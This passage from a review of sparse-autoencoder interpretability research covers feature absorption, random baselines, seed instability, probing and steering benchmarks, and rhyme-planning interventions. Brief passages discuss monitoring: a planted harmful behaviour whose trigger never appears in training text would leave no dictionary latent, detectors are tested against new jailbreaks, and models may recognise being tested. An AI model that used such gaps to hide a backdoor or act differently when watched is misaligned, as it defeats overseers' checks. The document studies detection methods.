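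They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. In one dictionary, a latent seemed to mark tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had found. That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

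Zeroing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model evidently used the "starts with S" feature on this word, but through a latent whose obvious description doesn't mention spelling.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common this was by comparing the dictionary with the probe:

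$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens where another latent has absorbed the letter}}{\text{tokens where the probe gets the letter right}}.$$

They found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, including some they trained on two other language models. Larger dictionaries and sparser ones had higher rates. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because the count includes only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

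Researchers usually describe a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most, which hides the cases it misses. In the network that adds two-digit numbers, for example, sums whose units digits are both 9 always involve a carry. A latent specific to those sums could absorb the carry, leaving the general carry latent inactive on them. A researcher who reads the sums that most activate the carry latent will see only carries and conclude that it represents the carry feature. She would have to look at sums where the latent is inactive to find the carries it misses.

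### Recovery when the features are known

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so researchers also test dictionaries on artificial activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The dictionaries match these numbers, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

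The researchers compared TopK with three other architectures. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a dictionary that always outputs the average activation.

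When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three must have failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

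In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, although Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency and fewer of the most common ones.

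The test assumes that features are independent and linear, which real features may not be. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That may be true of hierarchies, because of absorption, but it isn't obviously true of every kind of structure. They also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features include hierarchies and correlations, and TopK again did best.

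### Spurious latents and missing features

Discovery with a dictionary can go wrong when a latent matches no feature (a spurious latent) or when a feature has no latent (a missing feature). BatchTopK made both errors when all features were equally common, since nearly every feature lacked a latent and nearly every latent matched no particular feature. Absorption involves milder versions of both errors, because the general latent misses some cases and the specific one mixes two features.

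A researcher can investigate a suspected spurious latent by checking it on new inputs, comparing it with a null baseline and intervening on it. Controlling the false discovery rate helps limit chance associations, though a latent may be reliably associated with a label and still match no feature. A missing feature is harder to investigate because there is no latent to test. Chanin and colleagues found gaps in the "starts with S" latent only because they had thought of first letters and trained a probe for them, which can't be done for a concept that nobody has named.

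The absence of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the adding network does or does not represent the carry. Let $r$ be the probability that a dictionary contains a recognisable latent for the carry if the network represents it, and assume that she would never mistake another latent for it. If she searches the dictionary and finds no such latent, the probability that the network still represents the carry is

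$$\frac{1-r}{(1-r)+1} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

With TopK's recovery rate of 43%, the probability falls from 50% to 36%. With a rate of 8%, it falls only to 48%. She would need a rate of 95% to lower it to about 5%. Real recovery rates are unknown and may be higher or lower than these. Without an estimate of $r$, she cannot say how much her failed search should lower the probability.

The evidence is weaker still for rare features. If a feature has strength $c$ and appears in a fraction $p$ of inputs, leaving it out adds roughly $p\,c^2$ to the average squared error. In the artificial data, omitting one of the most common features therefore adds about 20,000 times as much error as omitting one of the rarest. Training can often reduce the loss more by adding a latent for a frequent combination of common features than by adding one for a rare feature. In the extreme case, a model has a planted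 harmful behaviour and the dictionary's training text never contains the trigger, so a latent for the trigger would not reduce the training loss.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary needs learned features to score well by training dictionaries in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them. In the *frozen encoder*, fixed random weights determine what each latent responds to, but training can change its threshold and decoder direction. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

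The evaluation included three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents from the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Half of those texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing selects the one or few latents that best separate texts with a named concept from texts without it, and trains a classifier on those latents. Causal editing inserts latent values from "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

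In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and trained dictionaries scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The fuller results below are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
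|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder, the only baseline whose latents respond to random patterns, also did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds each, the remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that the baselines perform as well as the trained dictionaries.

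The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of around 0.02 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these latents have practically no chance of aligning closely with an arbitrary feature, but the latents can still learn part of its direction. In the absorption experiment, a component with a similarity of only 0.12 affected how the model spelled a word.

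Some of the similarity between frozen and trained dictionaries in causal editing is also uninformative. The score averages two rates, how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and probes on it performed at chance, but it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. The soft-frozen result on Gemma is more troubling because both dictionaries in that comparison scored well above 0.5.

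The main criticism still holds despite these qualifications. If a dictionary with constrained random directions comes close to the usual scores, those scores can't establish that the directions are features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new architecture also run the three baselines.

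The metrics may be at fault, and the dictionaries may be better than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports the first possibility. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, partly by training 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare each score with how well the dictionary recovered the true features. A perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones on a metric that measures how well a dictionary can remove a spurious correlation.

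Sparse probing did much better and generally gave higher scores to dictionaries that had recovered the features more closely. But when probes used 16 latents to detect single features, nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99, while the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Dictionaries with similar probing scores can therefore differ substantially in how well they recover the features. Chanin also found that scores from two single runs of the one-latent test on a Gemma dictionary had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The difference between Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionary and their best baseline was smaller, at 0.03.

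This equally weakens the inference that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones and any claim that a high score shows a dictionary has found the network's features. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing this way, because the artificial features have no meaning in language and there is no model to edit.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another null baseline randomises the network instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained dictionaries on versions with random weights, with and without the original word embeddings, and on the models before training. As a control, they replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word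 occurred, so that no information about the text remained.

For each dictionary, a language model described 100 latents, then judged from the descriptions which words in a text would activate them. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, where the random networks scored lower. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and random networks.

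As with the probes on the randomised BERT, the reason may be that a random network passes its input along in scrambled form. Suppose that word embeddings are already sparse combinations of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $D$ is a table of directions and $\mathbf{z}$ a code with few active entries. Multiplying by any random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z},$$

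which is the same sparse code with a different table of directions. A dictionary can then find latents for particular words, and its descriptions of them will be correct. Heap and colleagues also ran toy experiments in which a random two-layer network made its inputs look sparser than before. They leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

The random baseline may therefore have scored well because it inherited real structure from the data. If so, its latents may accurately describe what the network represents, but they cannot show what the network learned, because it had learned nothing. The same problem applies to a latent for the digit 8 in a network trained to add, since that latent might have existed before training and play no part in how the network adds.

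Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, while latents in the random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. This suggests that latents in the trained models' later layers reflect something more abstract than individual words, and the researchers expressly do not claim that dictionaries find only what a random network contains.

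### Different seeds, different latents

If each network had one correct list of features and dictionaries found it, training a dictionary twice would give the same latents both times. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by comparing two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the random seed that set their starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity. The paper counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

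Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two dictionaries. For larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160m and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would appear in just one. The latents therefore seem to divide into a core that recurs across training runs and a large remainder that rarely does.

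The latents found in no other dictionary included the least frequently active ones. Many had poor descriptions, but some had good ones. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest partner in the other dictionary was an unrelated latent for letters inside longer words. A latent like the one for citations may well match a real feature that the other dictionary missed, so latents that don't recur aren't necessarily spurious. A latent that recurs may still not be genuine, since every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and different seeds could well share the same mistake.

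Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account of the instability. In a large study across seeds, models and architectures, they found that stable latents account for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. Unstable latents individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. With artificial data, they also showed that a feature may occupy several dimensions that dictionaries find consistently but divide into different latents with each seed.

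For example, if a network represents digits as points around a circle in a plane, a dictionary has to approximate the circle with a few straight directions, and many choices of directions work about equally well. Two researchers could then recover the same plane but list different latents. They could see this agreement by comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span, but not by reading the latents one at a time.

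Paulo and Belrose conclude, more pragmatically, that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. They also found that longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Since TopK did best at recovering artificial features, stability and recovery may favour different architectures. But TopK's advantage may not carry over to real networks, because Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK were competitive there too.

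### Is there one correct dictionary?

Some of these failures may be a matter of size and settings. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a network's representation of a text $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions of "atomic" features and at most $K$ entries of $z(x)$ are active. They also require the directions to be distinct enough that $z(x)$ can always be worked out from $f(x)$.

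Under these assumptions, they prove a kind of identifiability, provided the texts cover every combination of $K$ features with sufficiently varied strengths. Any dictionary that reproduces $f$ exactly must then allow at least $K$ active features, and one smaller than $A$ must sometimes use at least $2K$. An exact dictionary with the same size and the same $K$ as $A$ can differ from it only in the order of its entries. The theorem does not rule out different dictionaries that are larger than $A$, or that match its size but use more active features. The researchers give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". She can then use one word instead of two, but to describe a tree standing alone she would need an extra word to cancel the sidewalk.

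Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a "recovery principle" for real dictionaries, which are too small to hold every feature and do not reconstruct activations exactly. A dictionary with a suitable sparsity setting and a loss close enough to the lowest possible will approximately recover the most common features in its training text. Larger dictionaries add progressively rarer ones. The basic theorem requires that each feature in a pair sometimes occur without the other, which rules out hierarchies such as "short" and "starts with S". Another theorem extends an adjusted form of the principle to hierarchies. It implies that a general feature lost in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a sufficiently large one.

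They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, and some general features did disappear and then return as size increased.

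These results are evidence against the view that latents are mostly arbitrary. They are compatible with the instability across seeds, because a small dictionary's latents can persist in larger ones even if the additional latents vary from run to run. They are harder to reconcile with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. The theory predicts this worsening over a range of intermediate sizes, but embedding models and the inner layers of language models may also behave differently.

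The proofs also concern dictionaries that are close to optimal, which training may not find. In the artificial test with equal frequencies, three architectures learned the wrong directions, even though TopK showed that the right ones could be found. Matching latents across sizes and datasets is evidence that they reflect something stable in the representation, but showing that the network uses it would take interventions.

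Even if the theory is correct, it gives researchers no reason to trust a dictionary about rare features. It implies that a dictionary with fewer latents than the network has features will leave out the rare ones, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say the number of features in the network is unknown and probably very large.

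## Are dictionaries better at finding unknown concepts than at handling known ones?

Dictionaries are probably better at finding unknown concepts than at handling known ones, at least for questions about a collection of texts. Simpler methods usually beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer, but dictionaries have done well at producing candidate concepts to test, though in few comparisons. There is less evidence of a similar advantage for questions about a network's mechanism.

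Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs or wants a chatbot to be less sycophantic, and an output when someone asks what makes people click on headlines. They argue that the well-known negative results on sparse autoencoders come from tasks where the concept is an input, and that the most promising positive results come from tasks where it is an output. An earlier version of their paper, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025), was titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". In the published version, they drop the second half of the title and allow that dictionaries may become useful for known concepts too.

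### Detecting and steering known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected dictionaries to help with their 113 classification tasks. An ordinary probe weighs thousands of activations, so with little data it can easily fit accidental patterns. A probe that reads only a few latents should make fewer such mistakes, if those latents capture the concept. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples.

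Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods by imitating a working researcher, who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. They ran this procedure with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and then again with dictionary probes added. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary probe did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression also did better than dictionary probes when some training labels were wrong or when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

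A single latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes that read every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reading every token raised the share of tasks on which dictionary probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that could also use every token, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the study's two lead authors, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared after the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

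*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples, and harder test examples in which a related word had a different meaning. In the steering test, the model had to work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, on relevance and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

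| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA retrains a model with little compute by adding a small number of new weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

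The dictionaries' own descriptions were often poor, so drawing the concepts from them may not have given dictionaries an advantage. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of descriptions closed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering. The remaining detection gap is hard to interpret, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the network, scored 0.914.

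Peng and colleagues offer simple explanations for both sets of results. A dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe that reads the latents has less information to use. Prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

### Google DeepMind's change of priority

At about the same time, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran its own test, described in a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and evaluated the detectors on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, including new jailbreaks (phrasings meant to trick a model into complying). A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that read about 20 latents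 could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their own result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups had also found negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team reasoned that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The researchers had also come to doubt that a network has one true set of concepts for a dictionary to find. They still expected dictionaries to help people explore mysterious failures in models, and they saw hypothesis generation from labelled texts as one encouraging sign. Their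 decision is therefore compatible with Peng and colleagues' position, although they were less optimistic overall.

By the end of 2025 the team had changed its approach more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress on a proxy task, a testable stand-in for the real goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. The team still runs exploratory projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate the findings. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

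### Generating hypotheses from texts

Peng and colleagues' main example of discovery about data is a 2025 method by Rajiv Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors, and colleagues. The researcher starts with a collection of texts and a number for each, such as news headlines and how many people clicked on them, and wants to know which concepts in the headlines predict clicks.

First, a language model converts each headline into an embedding, and the researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. The autoencoder gives headline $n$ a code whose entry $z_{nj}$ measures how active latent $j$ is on that headline.

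Next, a statistical model selects the latents that best predict clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives the LASSO as an example, a form of linear regression that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(y_n - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_j z_{nj}\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\beta_j|,$$

where $y_n$ is the number of clicks, $\beta_0$ a constant and $\beta_j$ the weight on latent $j$. The second term works like the sparsity penalty in a dictionary's training, so a larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents on the list.

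For each selected latent, a language model then compares the headlines that activate it most with headlines that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference. This description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks".

Finally, the researcher tests the hypothesis on headlines not used in the earlier steps. A language model labels each headline by whether it mentions protests, without access to the latent. The researcher then checks whether those labels predict clicks.

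Peng and colleagues, who developed this method, report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The alternatives included asking a language model for hypotheses directly, topic models (which group words that tend to occur together) and n-grams (short sequences of words). They also tried applying the same selection to the raw embeddings, without a dictionary. This comparison is the most informative about dictionaries because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. A single entry of a raw embedding tends to mix several concepts, so a short description of it is likely to be vague or wrong.

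Movva and colleagues also used a procedure of this kind to look for features of chatbot responses that predicted which response people preferred (described in Peng and colleagues). They found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. Few researchers would have thought to test for the second pattern.

Selection by prediction alone can also produce uninteresting hypotheses. For example, a dictionary of speeches in the US Congress has a latent for North Dakota and its communities. This latent might predict a speaker's party only because the state's representatives belonged to one party at the time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses this by letting the researcher specify variables, such as the speaker's state, for the selection step to take into account. A latent then has to predict the party better than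 those variables do.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also uses latents as candidate hypotheses, and argues that anyone who generates hypotheses on this scale should test them on the same scale. Its dictionary comes from an outside collection of texts, so the candidate concepts are fixed before the researcher looks at her own data. This partly removes the difference between exploratory and confirmatory use, because she knows how many tests to correct for even if nobody singled out one concept in advance.

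### Why an unreliable latent may do little harm

Latents can miss cases, mix concepts or depend on the random seed. Peng and colleagues mainly argue that these faults matter less in discovery, because once researchers have named a concept, they can label the texts for it directly and stop using the activations.

For example, the latent for "living room" failed as a detector in French. It would still have been useful as a source of hypotheses, because a language model given the description "mentions of living rooms" could find the phrase in French too.

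A small calculation makes the same point. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines mention protests and readers click on them 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the other 900. A latent is active on only 40 of the 100, which are otherwise typical, and on no other headlines. As a detector it misses 60% of the cases. But the click rate is 1.5% where the latent is active, and where it is inactive the rate is

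$$\frac{60 \times 1.5\% + 900 \times 1.0\%}{960} \approx 1.03\%.$$

The difference in click rates is 0.47 percentage points, almost the same as the true 0.50, so the latent still has a good chance of making the list. Direct labelling then recovers the other 60 headlines and the correct difference.

A bad description is a bigger problem than a latent that misses cases. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a researcher labelled texts by that description, the labels would predict nothing and she would discard a real finding. But she would not publish a false one, which is why Peng and colleagues can call the procedure falsifiable.

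Direct labelling has limits even for claims about data. It cannot recover a concept that no latent suggested. The language model that labels the texts can make mistakes, and if it also wrote the descriptions, it may repeat mistakes it made there. A concept that predicts clicks on new headlines may still not cause those clicks. To find out, a publisher would have to show different readers different headlines for the same story.

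### Why mechanisms still need interventions

The argument works for headlines because whether a headline mentions protests does not depend on what any network computes. A claim about a mechanism is about the activations themselves, so researchers cannot ignore them.

Suppose someone exploring the addition network finds a latent described as "sums with a carry". A short program can correctly label which sums have a carry, but those labels depend only on arithmetic, so they can't show how the network adds. To show that it adds by carrying, the researcher has to intervene on its activations, and for that she needs a direction to change.

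The latent's faults matter again here. If it is inactive on a third of the sums with a carry, setting it to zero will not affect those sums, and she may underestimate how much carries matter. Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" latent was similarly inactive on the word "short". She could instead use her labels to fit a better direction, but that would be a supervised method for a known concept, and she would have gotten only the idea from the dictionary. The idea is still useful if nobody would have thought of the concept otherwise.

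Peng and colleagues are right that it is easy to check whether a proposed feature is active while a language model adds, but a latent can be active without affecting the answer. Their main example of discovering mechanisms is a study of a language model by Lindsey and colleagues, who did use interventions to test their account of how the model plans rhymes.

In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, and choosing latents with labelled examples improved detection but not steering. So even when a latent closely tracks a concept, changing it may not make the model express that concept. Even successful steering shows only that a direction can bring about an output. The model may not use that direction for this purpose in ordinary runs, as was the case with the parasite features in Pythia-1b.

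Smith and colleagues also distinguish learning about data from learning about a model. They point out that a researcher who wants to find flaws in a dataset before training a model on it can use a dictionary made for a different model, because only the properties of the data matter. In their own project, they found dictionaries as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models.

### How well the distinction holds up

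Peng and colleagues based their distinction on existing results, so those results can't be an independent test of it. The main evidence is two large negative studies and two positive ones, which also differ in other ways. Both negative studies used public, general-purpose dictionaries trained on the activations of individual tokens. Movva and colleagues trained theirs on embeddings of whole texts, from the same kind of material they wanted to study. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method rather than a standard sparse autoencoder. Discovery may have gone better partly because the dictionaries suited the task.

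Some tasks also fall between the two categories, because the user specifies a general kind of concept and relies on the dictionary for the particular ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-authored, describes a tool for grouping texts. For example, a user can ask to group texts by news topic, and a language model suggests phrases such as "sports" and "politics". The tool then keeps only the latents whose descriptions resemble those phrases.

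Results on known concepts have also improved. Peng and colleagues cite several, including work on removing concepts from image generators. In *Steering LLMs?*, a direct response to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the tags people had given their posts as labels. They scored each latent by how well its activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. With these pairs, steering Gemma-2-9B worked about as well on several sites as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Results changed only modestly when they didn't filter latents by their effect on the output, so many latents that simply matched a tag could also steer the model towards it, contrary to what AxBench might lead readers to expect.

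The comparison with LoRA favours the dictionary, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball" are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on descriptions from the public dictionary. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some latent matched well. They showed that a dictionary can be used to steer towards concepts it has captured, but it may not have captured the particular concept someone needs.

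This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the contrast between known and unknown concepts. Suppose that a dictionary has a good latent for 40% of all concepts. If an examiner chooses the concept, the dictionary will fail 60% of the time. Now suppose that ten concepts predict clicks and a researcher would be glad to learn of any of them. If the dictionary's gaps are independent, the chance that it contains at least one of the ten is

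$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 99.4\%,$$

and on average it will contain four. The same dictionary would look poor in a benchmark of known concepts and impressive as a tool for discovery. Discovery is a more forgiving test because nobody counts the concepts that are missing from the list. For the same reason, a list of good discoveries is weak evidence that the dictionary is complete.

It is harder to assess the objection that methods needing fewer resources might discover just as much. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and compared it with the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences on which the latent and the labels differed were mislabelled. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Another latent responded mainly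 to punctuation in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, which led the researchers to notice that ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often.

They later found that logistic regression could have revealed both problems without the dictionary. A classifier trained on CoLA's faulty labels flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, although the latent was more accurate on them. For the second dataset, they ran their classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

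But in both cases the researchers already knew what the problem was when they tried the simpler method. Smith and colleagues similarly found, through a latent for question marks, that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They think simpler methods might have found such flaws given more time, but they are not sure they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that dictionaries have an advantage in principle. A classifier yields one direction, which may combine several patterns, while a dictionary can separate them into latents that a researcher can examine individually.

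For hypotheses about text, asking a language model directly is probably the strongest alternative to using a dictionary. It did worse in Movva and colleagues' comparison, but newer models may propose better hypotheses. A fairer comparison would be to plant several unfamiliar patterns in a dataset and give it to two groups of researchers who don't know what the patterns are. One group would have a dictionary, and the other would have only probes and a current language model. Researchers could then also count the patterns each group missed, which existing studies of discovery don't do.

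## Has open-ended search found mechanisms that later tests upheld?

Open-ended search has found at least one mechanism that later tests upheld, though not in every model. This mechanism lets Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, select a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Researchers looking for the cause of malicious behaviour in another model found directions that control that behaviour, but follow-up work suggests these are only part of the mechanism. Two other well-known cases, a game in which teams hunted for a planted objective and a method that describes activations in words, have mostly produced leads that other evidence had to confirm.

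### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers did not know whether the model improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or chose the rhyme first and wrote towards it. They expected improvisation.

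Their proxy was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of the network's neurons from their input. Researchers can put the transcoder in place of the neurons and calculate how strongly each latent influenced the others and the final word on a single prompt. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, includes error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

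The graph for "rabbit" contradicted the researchers' expectation. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Latents for the sound of "grab it" had activated them.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the model by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and adding a "green" latent found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline. They also injected planned words in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) cites this figure.

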